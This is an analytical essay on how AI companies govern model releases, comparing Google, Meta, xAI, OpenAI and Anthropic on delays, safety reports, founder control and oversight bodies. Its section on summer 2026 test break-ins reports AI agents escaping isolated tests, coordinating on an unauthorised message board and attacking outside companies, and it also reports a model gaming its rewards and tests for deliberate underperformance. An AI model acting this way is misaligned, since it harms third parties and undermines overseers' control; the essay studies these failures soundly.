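Google held back a chatbot for much longer than Anthropic held back Mythos. It demonstrated LaMDA, a model built for conversation, in May 2021 but did not offer the public a chatbot based on it until March 2023. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Google executives had told staff the company had more "reputational risk" than a start-up and so had to move more conservatively. People trusted Google's search engine, and a chatbot that invented facts could have damaged that trust. A company without a mission guardian can therefore still be cautious because it has a profitable business to protect.

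Google abandoned that caution when it faced competition. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red" and opened its own chatbot to the public within four months. Google had also lost staff by waiting. Noam Shazeer, who had helped build an earlier chatbot that Google would not release, left in 2021 to start his own company. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Google paid $2.7 billion for a deal that brought him back. He left again in June 2026 to join OpenAI.

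Other delays at Google had nothing to do with safety. It unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026, promised to release it in June, and still had not done so in August. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the company's failure to make coding a priority. Outsiders who saw only the missed dates could easily have mistaken the delay for restraint. Nolan also reports that researchers were leaving for AI companies that had not yet gone public, hoping to get rich from their shares. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on proteins, went to Anthropic, so Anthropic's mission guardian evidently did not stop it from recruiting one of Google's best-known scientists.

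### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late safety report

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a safety report. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised such reports to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

Google published a six-page summary in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager", according to Fortune. On 28 April, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google added that outside testers had examined the model, but did not name them. Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that a detailed report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. In that report, published in June, Google disclosed that the model had crossed an early-warning threshold for helping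 with cyberattacks. Google had found only that a successor might be dangerous within months, but defenders could have used that warning in March, when the model was released.

In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the 2024 commitments, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Google told TIME that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. But it also said that the institute received the model only after the release, too late for its findings to delay the launch.

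Under the commitments, companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risk. Google could have complied by stating in March that no government had tested the model. It argued in its defence that the model was still a preview, but anyone could use the preview, so the public faced whatever risks it carried. No evidence has emerged that Google skipped its own tests or that the late report led to harm. The problem was mainly poor disclosure, and nobody outside management had the power to require better disclosure.

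### Who reviews a model at Google

Google DeepMind (2025) says its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews ethics and safety assessments and puts safeguards in place. The council is internal, and Google can change its members and powers at any time.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff test a new model for dangerous abilities before its first release to outsiders. If an ability reaches a "critical" level, they must write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The "appropriate governance function" then decides whether to accept the case. An earlier version of the framework named three internal councils that might make this decision, but the April 2026 version does not say who decides. OpenAI's safety committee, for all its faults, has publicly known members who can be questioned under oath.

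Google's framework lets reviewers take rivals' models into account when judging the risk of misuse. If an equally capable model with few safeguards is already public, the framework treats the risk added by Google's release as probably low. That can be correct for a single release, because an attacker who already has one such tool gains little from another, but it also means one careless company can lower the standard for everyone else. Anthropic permits similar reasoning, but both its board and its trust must approve if its case depends heavily on that argument. This is one of the few points where a guardian clearly adds a step that Google lacks.

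Google's disclosure has improved a lot since the dispute. It published a separate frontier safety report for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and its review of Gemini 4 was even more thorough. On 30 September 2026, Google gave the first version of Gemini 4, Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Vetted defenders got it without the usual guardrails, and Google said the model had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*).

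On 13 October, Dragan and Popa (2026) set out Google's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It covers independent outside testing for risks from weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. It also covers whether the model deliberately did badly on tests. Google found that Argon was automating parts of AI research but not significantly speeding up the whole process.

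Google announced a stronger version, Carbon, on 28 October and opened it to developers and consumers 13 days later, on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The gap for Mythos was nine weeks, but a long wait by Google would have protected fewer people because Anthropic and OpenAI had already released models with similar cyber skills by November.

Argon shows that a company without mission guardians will sometimes restrict a release to defenders first. It is weaker evidence that guardians make no difference, because Google acted nearly six months after Anthropic set the example and had seen customers accept it. Regulation had also tightened, and both the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 now require large developers to document severe risks.

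### Why Meta opened its models, then closed them

Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so he can settle any dispute there about releases. Until 2025 he usually chose to publish the weights of Meta's best models, called Llama. In a 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he argued that open models let developers avoid depending on one supplier and are safer because many people can examine them. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a rival's closed AI as it had depended on Apple's phones. Giving models away cost Meta little because it earned its money from advertising.

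The public gained from this policy. For example, a hospital could run Llama on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. The public also took on a risk that Meta could not reverse. Fortune reported that Llama 4 came out in April 2025 with a safety summary about as thin as the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A year later Meta changed course. On 8 April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models. In August Meta published the weights of Glimmer, a series of smaller models. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had trained them to imitate Muse Spark.

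Danger, competition and cost could each explain the switch. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", so he had at least considered the danger. Meta also tested Muse Spark extensively before releasing it, and the model refused 98% of requests in one test related to biological weapons, according to Fortune. Such refusals are reliable only while Meta hosts the model, so closing it made the safeguards more effective, whatever Meta's motive was.

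But the commercial explanations fit the timing better. Llama 4 had a middling reception. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* reports that Meta then spent $14.3 billion on a deal that brought in Alexandr Wang to lead its AI work, and offered some engineers hundreds of millions of dollars each. Giving away the resulting model would have let rivals benefit from that spending. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reports that Meta's shares rose 6% on the day of the release, although investors may have been reacting to the model's quality.

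The release of Glimmer also looks commercial. Zuckerberg justified it by citing competition from China, and Fortune adds that Meta wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors. A company worried mainly about danger might also publish weaker models and keep its strongest one closed, so Meta's doing this doesn't rule out safety as a motive. The safety explanation would be more convincing if Meta had named an ability that made Muse Spark too risky to publish and shown that Glimmer lacked it.

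### xAI's abandoned benefit status

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 as an ordinary company and a month later turned it into a benefit corporation, with the stated purpose of having a "material positive impact" on society and the environment overall. Under Nevada law, that status required a yearly outside assessment and a published report, according to The Decoder. The company dropped the status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly betraying its mission, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

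For more than a year, hardly anyone noticed that xAI had given up its benefit corporation status. The Future of Life Institute records that xAI was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation in May 2025. That spring, Fan and Nguyen still listed it with OpenAI and Anthropic among the start-ups with novel structures. A status that a founder can cancel without the public finding out cannot reassure rivals or customers. Keeping the status would probably not have changed xAI's releases, since benefit corporation laws give outsiders so little power, but critics could have checked the yearly report.

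### Grok's releases

xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers users on Musk's social network, X. In May 2025 it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and began publishing those instructions. In July, after xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, it produced posts praising Hitler. The company deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologised.

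xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, the day after those posts. Users soon found that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, and xAI changed its instructions again within a week. There was no safety report at launch. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks later. In it, the company describes the model's knowledge of biology as its "area of highest concern" and says it significantly exceeds that of human experts. Outside testers found its ability to carry out cyberattacks to be below a human professional's. For six weeks anyone could pay to use a model with expert biological knowledge, and its maker had not told the public about the concern or explained its safeguards.

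The more damaging failure emerged in late December 2025, when X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in revealing clothes or sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute, and that some 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Most of the victims were not xAI's customers, so the harm was an externality. A tester with no scientific expertise could have found the problem before launch by typing the same requests.

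On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British government criticised this for turning the abuse into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok over the following days. The British regulator Ofcom, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Two days later X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations the same month. No director is known to have forced X's reversal. The order of events suggests that regulators influenced it, though public anger and commercial embarrassment probably did too.

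On 2 February SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. A scandal that halved xAI's value would now cost the combined company's shareholders a tenth of their investment, whereas xAI's shareholders would have lost half of theirs before the merger. Musk was the largest owner of both companies, so his loss in dollars would be similar, but xAI no longer had to attract investors on the strength of Grok alone.

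xAI's published testing has become broader. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had not tested for the last two when it wrote about Grok 4.

| Release | Known testing | First safety information | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Google's own and unnamed outsiders; UK institute only after release | After three weeks | Google expanded its summary, with a full report in June |
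| Grok 4, July 2025 | xAI's own, plus an outside cyber test | After six weeks | xAI changed the model's instructions |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Meta's own, under its safety framework | Same day | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 (partners only) | Google's own and independent outsiders | Safety account after 13 days | – |

### Founders whom nobody can remove

A founder with secure control can disappoint investors without being removed. In 2022 Meta's shares fell by 64% while Zuckerberg spent heavily on virtual reality, and the investor Brad Gerstner publicly urged him to cut back. An ordinary chief executive might have lost the job. Zuckerberg cut costs elsewhere but kept funding the project, which lost nearly $14 billion that year. He could therefore hold back a profitable model for six months if he thought it dangerous, and shareholders could not vote to stop him.

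Founders have not clearly used that freedom to slow a release for the public's sake, and some have pushed for faster work or fewer restrictions. In a memo to Gemini staff that The New York Times reported in February 2025, Brin recommended 60-hour weeks and complained that Google was building "nanny products" with too many filters. CNN reported in January 2026, citing an unnamed source, that Musk had objected to restrictions on Grok's image tool before the scandal. Both men could resist pressure from investors, so at least part of the haste was their own preference.

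Secure control also makes a company's promise to wait harder to believe. In Qi's game, a company's restraint helps most when its rival is certain that the company must wait. Zuckerberg can decide to wait, but nobody can hold him to that, and Meta went from open releases to closed ones and partly back within 16 months. Anthropic's founders have similar protection from investors through their 50.1% of general votes, but they cannot fill the four board seats that belong to the trust.

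If nobody inside a company can correct its founder, the public has to rely on the founder's character or on the law. That is risky when several companies build comparable models. If each of three founders had an independent one-in-five chance of misjudging a dangerous release, there would be a 49% chance that at least one of them did. A single misjudgment is enough to make a dangerous model available to everyone if its weights can be downloaded.

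## The cases compared: too little restraint, too much, and the cost

The table compares governance at the AI companies with governance at Ben & Jerry's, where refusing a licence to sell its ice cream was the equivalent of stopping a release.

| Arrangement | Who could stop a release | Known to have done so? | Information | Who could remove them | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's independent directors, 2000–2025 | The directors | Yes, but Unilever undid it | Managers, under a chief executive whom Unilever chose | Only each other, until the owner changed the bylaws | At least $25 million in promised gifts and purchases, plus legal fees |
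| OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2019–2023 | A majority of directors | No | Mostly what managers told them | No investor, but staff and Microsoft forced most of them out | More than nine in ten staff threatened to leave; later investors demanded a way out |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, since 2024 | The committee | It requested two delays, with no public names or dates | Managers' test results, and answers to its questions | Presumably the Foundation's board | Two delays of unknown length; any share discount unknown |
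| Anthropic's trust and board, since 2023 | The board; trustees only through directors they elect | No, but managers held back Mythos for about nine weeks | Reports by Anthropic's staff | Fellow trustees; perhaps a large majority of shareholders | Any share discount unknown; managers gave up some Mythos sales |
| Google | Managers and founders | Managers held back a chatbot for 22 months | Internal tests and councils | Founders can remove managers; nobody can remove founders | Researchers left; Google paid $2.7 billion to bring one back |
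| Meta | Zuckerberg | He kept Muse Spark's weights private | Internal tests | Nobody | None known from restraint |
| xAI | Musk | No launch; xAI restricted Grok's image tool after an outcry | Mostly internal tests | Nobody | None known from its year as a benefit corporation |

Managers were responsible for the longest known delays. OpenAI's committee is the only body outside management known to have delayed an AI model. Every guardian depended on managers for most of its evidence. The known costs come mainly from open conflict, partly because conflict leaves a public record, unlike a small discount on a company's shares.

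### Staff and suppliers who own shares

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the way public companies lose their social commitments "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers shareholders 10% more than the market price and plans to raise profits by polluting. Many shareholders may dislike the pollution, but each has too few votes to affect the result, so each takes the money. Directors who want to keep their jobs start polluting before a bidder appears.

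*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies protected their boards from shareholders, but they also paid staff and suppliers in shares. The chapter calls these staff and suppliers "superstakeholders", because they gain from growth and the company cannot operate without them. An unhappy shareholder can only sell, while engineers can walk out together and a cloud provider can cut off access to its computers. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft did that.

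The 2023 revolt fits this account closely. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause promise fits it less well, since Anthropic blamed its rivals, and competition could have produced the same decision at a company whose staff owned no stake in it. If every rival stopped and Anthropic's staff and suppliers still pushed it to continue, competition would not explain that pressure.

In 2025, two years after the staff revolt, OpenAI's safety committee gained a contractual power to halt releases. Two attorneys general had insisted on safeguards. This counts against the chapter's suggestion that drift may be inevitable, since drift can be avoided at least when an outside authority can refuse a restructuring.

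The evidence against the theory would be stronger if staff supported a costly delay that their company bore alone. This could happen under Anthropic's rules. If the trust chose a director for favouring caution and managers challenged the choice, employees might vote on the appointment. A vote for the director would mean that people with a lot of money at stake had sided with the trust.

### Guardians who answer to nobody

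Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may give in to pressure, but they think too much zeal is also a danger. "Benefit humanity" is too vague a goal to tie pay to, so guardians have no financial reason to do the job well. They may also face no penalty for doing it recklessly, since investors may be unable to dismiss them.

The first two rows of the table support them. The later rows contain no known case of excessive zeal, but three years without a rupture at OpenAI are weak evidence. Guardians whom investors cannot remove have caused about two ruptures in 25 company-years. At that rate, there would be a 79% chance of three years without a rupture, and the chance of none would fall below 5% only after about 37 company-years.

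A better test would be a case in which guardians blocked a profitable release over management's objections, the danger proved real, and the company kept its staff and funding. One such case would not refute a claim that guardians *may* do too much, but several would suggest that Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI were unusual.

Fried and Reiter also argue that guardians at one or two companies will do society little good, because unguarded rivals will take whatever opportunities those companies give up. Their argument is too pessimistic when the cautious company is ahead. Rivals took about four months to approach Mythos's cyber skills, and defenders could use part of that time. Google, which has no guardians, later gave its own model to defenders first. If Anthropic had been the last of four companies to build such a model, its restraint would have given defenders almost no extra time.

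A termination clause makes zealous guardians less dangerous to investors but also less likely to resist them. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians without such a clause. The companies that Sutskever and Murati founded fit this prediction, since neither gave guardians power over investors. A new AI company that raised money with guardians who could not be removed would count against the prediction, especially if several others followed.

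### Two tests for a company's structure

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss calls what OpenAI and Anthropic attempted "aligned structuring", which means dividing control and profits among founders, investors and others so that the public interest comes before profit in decisions about AI. He thinks lawmakers should encourage such a structure only if it changes decisions that would otherwise neglect safety or ethics, and only if it does not drive away so much capital and talent that society loses more than it gains. He is sceptical of the approach and thinks the best-known versions struggle to meet either condition.

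One of his reasons is close to the superstakeholder argument, that whoever supplies the money, computers or expertise has power that isn't written in any charter. Another is that directors with no financial stake may be worse at recognising a danger, even though they have less reason to hide one. The table's information column supports this second reason. Companies can fix part of the problem by recruiting experts, as OpenAI did with Kolter and Christiano, but experts who see only the evidence managers give them can still miss dangers.

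Weiss also doubts that capping profits makes investors more careful. A technology company may invest mainly to get early access to a model, so a cap on its financial return hardly affects its motives. A cap can even make investors less patient. Suppose an immediate release would return eight times their money, while a year of safety work would return either 20 times or twice, with equal chances. Waiting returns 11 times their money on average, so they wait. A cap of nine times their money lowers that average to 5.5, so they prefer to release immediately. The same cap favours waiting if immediate release is the financially riskier choice.

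The committee's two delays are the best evidence that these structures change decisions, contrary to Weiss. That evidence would be much stronger if it also showed that managers would have released a dangerous model without the committee.

OpenAI's $122 billion round and Anthropic's $93.5 billion public offering show that a leading company can raise money with guardians in place. But Weiss claims that the costs are too high for *most* AI start-ups, and the examples of two of the most sought-after companies in the world can't refute that. The claim would be refuted if ordinary start-ups with real guardians sold shares at similar prices and hired as easily as comparable companies without them.

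All of these accounts are consistent with guardians who rarely intervene. Staff and suppliers may have intimidated them, they may lack the information to object, or they may not yet have faced the issue on which they will overreach.

### The break-ins during testing in summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Only two of the four companies have guardians, but all four had the same kind of failure. It happened before any release decision that a guardian might have reviewed.

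OpenAI's case was the largest. In July its agents got out of an isolated test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

Anthropic's incidents each involved a single model instance working alone. Its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a testing partner's error had left them connected to the internet. Moon (2026) reported in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* that Meta also blamed its testing partner. Google's model entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

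Separately, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models attacked real people and organisations in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. In the Anthropic case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

**Disclosure.** OpenAI disclosed its case on 21 July, about a week after the main attack. That prompted Anthropic to search roughly 141,000 test records. It disclosed three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and encouraged other companies to do the same. Meta issued a statement on 5 August comparing its case to "previously reported instances with other companies", quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Google's case became public in September.

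The two companies with guardians disclosed first, but neither had found every incident by then. In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, which dated from January, so for about seven months neither its managers nor its trustees could have acted on it. At OpenAI, new episodes were still emerging in late September, including a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour, most of which had caused no known harm. Some of the episodes came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

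These counts cannot rank the companies. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six test runs, or about one in every 23,500 records it searched. A company that checked only a thousand records would probably find nothing, even if its models behaved just as badly. Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million records and found no further case as serious.

**Outside investigation.** OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, work at its offices for six days in total, according to beSpacific's repost of their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI and two outside research firms published reports on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). According to The Decoder, METR wants much more for a full investigation: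 complete records, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved and search their training data.

Anthropic agreed to give METR eight weeks to investigate, which the two could extend, and to let employees share confidential information with METR. No comparable investigation at Meta or Google is publicly known.

When a company invites outside reviewers in, the public may still not see their evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), though it removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions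 and say what kind of material was missing.

METR also used that access to disagree publicly with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Trustees who read only the company's own report would not have had that second opinion.

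Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own security tests, and stopped some risky training for several weeks. It resumed most of this work after adding software that stops a model when it tries to leave a test, and it set stricter rules for testing partners. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Altman admitted that OpenAI's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

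Anthropic also corrected its July account, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. In a simulated rerun of the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This is an improvement, but 30% is still far too high to rely on the models' own judgment if the isolation fails.

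Guardians may deserve some credit for the openness. But even if openness had nothing to do with governance, there would be a one-in-six chance that the two most open of the four companies were the two with guardians. Both companies also had other possible reasons to be open: OpenAI had attacked a company that could have made the attack public, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI said its safety committee would oversee the investigation, whereas Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the corrections without mentioning the trust or the board.

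Outside pressure continued after the disclosures. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that its inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Hugging Face could not have used benefit corporation law to make OpenAI more careful, and a committee that reviews only finished models would have found the problem too late. To prevent such failures, a guardian needs authority over testing, including tests that partners run.

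### What the safety work cost in execution

Anthropic has given a rare account of how much staff time caution takes. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. That spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work by early summer.

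If those engineers spent an average of ten weeks on the work and each costs $1 million a year, both of which are guesses, the direct cost was about $29 million. The features that customers did not get probably cost more. But Anthropic would have needed much of this work anyway, because thieves and rivals want its models, so most of the cost is due to running a valuable AI company, not to its trust. The work also did not cover the outside tests in which the break-ins occurred.

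### Why staff join, stay and leave

A company whose mission includes a promise to take the dangers of AI seriously may attract researchers who worry about them, and some may accept less money to work there. Once they own shares, they also have a reason to defend growth. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to at least $80 billion between two employee share sales, so a $1 million stake grew to about $2.8 million. An employee who joined to make AI safer could reasonably fear that a long delay would reduce that gain.

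According to *Amoral Drift*, employees paid only a salary tend to prefer a stable company, because they could lose their jobs if a gamble fails. This usual check on risk-taking is weak in AI. Skilled AI researchers can quickly find other jobs, so they have little to lose from a reckless launch and could gain a lot if they own shares.

Recruitment is weak evidence for telling the two motives apart. John Jumper's move from Google to Anthropic shows that a guardian did not deter a leading scientist, but Anthropic was also a few months from a listing that would make its shares easy to sell. The July letter calling for slower AI development is better evidence, because some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees signed it even though a slowdown could reduce the value of their shares. Still, they asked for coordination across the industry, not for Anthropic to slow down alone.

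Some staff decided that the mission no longer justified staying. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. His estimate suggests that Coxon and those who stayed may disagree less about the danger than about whether working at Anthropic reduces it.

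By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026), OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Both statements could be true, since OpenAI had paused some training that summer but had also discovered serious failures late. Two resignations are not enough to establish how many employees share these views, but Robinson's job put him in an unusually good position to see how the company turned test results into public claims.

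In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to quit. When they leave, a company loses their skills, and it becomes harder to recruit others by appealing to the company's mission. Former employees can also advise governments or work for outside evaluators.

But guardians depend on people inside the company for information. OpenAI's old board learned of a skipped safety review from an employee in a hallway. If one employee in ten would report such a thing, a randomly chosen team of five would have a 41% chance of including at least one of them. If half of the employees willing to report resigned, the chance would fall to 24%. At Anthropic, departing staff would also give up any say in an employee vote over a director. Bengio's advice is therefore more persuasive for people whose managers already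 ignore their warnings than for those who can still get evidence to a director or an outside evaluator.

Companies could instead change how caution affects staff pay. *Amoral Drift* discusses shares that employees receive only if the company meets safety goals, typically over three years, and debt that turns into shares if founders abandon the mission. The debt would let a start-up pay staff in cash, but few investors want to buy it. Safety-linked shares are hard to design because some dangers take longer than three years to appear and someone has to measure safety. The chapter suggests an outside body like Anthropic's trust, because boards might set goals that are too easy.

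The measure used to set pay also matters. If pay had depended on the number of reported break-ins, Anthropic's staff would have lost money by searching again in August and finding the one from January.

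## How the effect of governance could be measured and tested

Counting reported security breaches favours companies that don't look for them, and most easily collected measures have a similar flaw. A useful measure has to begin with how much better or worse off everyone is because a company had one governance arrangement instead of another.

### What to estimate

Suppose a company makes one release decision under its present governance and would have made another under a different arrangement. Let W be the expected benefit of a decision to everyone, minus the expected harm. Then

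effect of governance = W(actual decision) − W(counterfactual decision) − K

where K is the added cost of running the arrangement. The change in the decision, its consequences for the public and the cost to the company each need different evidence. The minutes of a safety committee might prove that the committee delayed a model by a month, but they would not show whether that month protected anyone. If governance changed nothing, the effect is −K, a small waste.

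W depends on what the company could reasonably have known at the time. A company that releases a dangerous model has decided badly even if no disaster follows. When disasters are rare, judging companies by outcomes would mostly measure luck.

K, the cost to society, is usually smaller than the loss to a company's owners. If investors pay less for new shares because the company has guardians, existing owners lose roughly what the new investors gain. Society loses from this only if the higher cost of capital keeps the company from building something worthwhile. K also includes the time of directors and of the staff who prepare evidence for them.

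The researcher must also specify which alternative arrangement they are comparing the existing one with. Without its trust, Anthropic might have a board controlled by its founders or by venture investors, and those two boards could make opposite decisions about the same model.

### When a delay pays for itself

In an example with illustrative figures, a company delays a model by four months. The model would have brought the public $2 billion of benefits a month, so the delay costs $8 billion. The delay is meant to reduce the risk of a disaster that would do $500 billion of damage. It breaks even if it cuts the chance of that disaster by 1.6 percentage points (8/500). If the committee responsible for the delay cost another $100 million to run, the break-even reduction would rise to 1.62 points.

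If a rival releases an equivalent model after two months, the public gets the benefits from then on, so the delay costs only $4 billion and the break-even point falls to 0.8 points. But the rival's release may also remove some of the protection the delay provides. The table is based on the assumption that a four-month delay with no rival would cut the chance of disaster by 2 points.

| Case | Cost of delay | Cut in chance of disaster | Net gain |
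|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | $8 billion | 2 points | $2 billion |
| Rival after two months; only the first company's model is dangerous | $4 billion | 2 points | $6 billion |
| Rival after two months; both models are dangerous, and each month of delay protects equally | $4 billion | 1 point | $1 billion |
| Rival after two months; both models are dangerous, and protection needs a repair that takes four months | $4 billion | None | −$4 billion |

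A rival can make the same delay in a company's release much more valuable or completely pointless. Knowing how long the company waited is of little use without knowing what danger it was waiting to reduce and who else could cause the same harm.

An estimate of governance's effect should count only what governance caused. If a delay was worth $2 billion but there was a three-in-four chance that managers would have waited anyway, governance's expected contribution is $500 million before its own costs. The discount for what managers would have done anyway would be large for the Mythos delay, because there is no public evidence that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust caused it.

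### Counting changed decisions

The simplest research design is to count how often a committee changed what managers had planned. Researchers would need the launch plan from before the review, the committee's requests and the terms of the final release. Kolter's testimony gives the number of formal requests for delay at OpenAI, which was two, but not the number of models the committee reviewed. Two requests in five reviews would suggest that managers often bring models that aren't ready, while two in 50 would look more like routine approval.

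A count of zero interventions is even harder to interpret. If a committee reviews 20 releases and changes none, its true intervention rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The record also omits risky plans that managers drop before the review. Researchers could find some of these if managers had to file their first launch plan before discussing it with anyone on the committee, but managers might then add features they expected the committee to reject.

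### Before and after a change in governance

Researchers can also compare a company's releases before and after its governance changed. They could measure the weeks of outside testing, the time from the end of training to release, or the delay before a safety report appeared. The main difficulty is that other things changed at about the same time.

| Change | What complicates the comparison |
|---|---|
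| xAI gives up benefit corporation status, May 2024 | Musk controlled the company before and after |
| OpenAI's safety committee becomes independent of management, September 2024 | OpenAI released o1, a new kind of model, that month |
| OpenAI restructures, October 2025 | Four leading companies released models within two weeks in November |
| Anthropic's trust gains the right to fill a majority of board seats, February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its pause promise and began using Mythos internally that month |

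For over a year, hardly any outsiders knew that xAI's legal duty had changed, so rivals and customers could not react to it. That would make it easier to attribute a difference in xAI's releases to the legal duty itself, if there were enough releases to compare.

Competition also speeds up everyone's releases over time. Qi notes that 29 months passed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but only four between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Almost any arrangement adopted later would therefore seem to make a company hastier. One remedy is to subtract the change at a company whose governance stayed the same:

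effect = (OpenAI after − OpenAI before) − (Google after − Google before)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that OpenAI's testing time fell from ten weeks to seven while Google's fell from nine to four. OpenAI's fell by three weeks and Google's by five, so the estimated effect of OpenAI's new governance is two extra weeks of testing. The method works only if both companies' testing times would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful when Google has advertising profits and OpenAI needs investors.

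A delay may also reflect a company's large lead in capability. Qi predicts that a company in this position will wait longer for purely commercial reasons, because it can improve the product without much fear of a rival. Delaying a breakthrough model is therefore weaker evidence of concern for the public than delaying a model that rivals are about to match.

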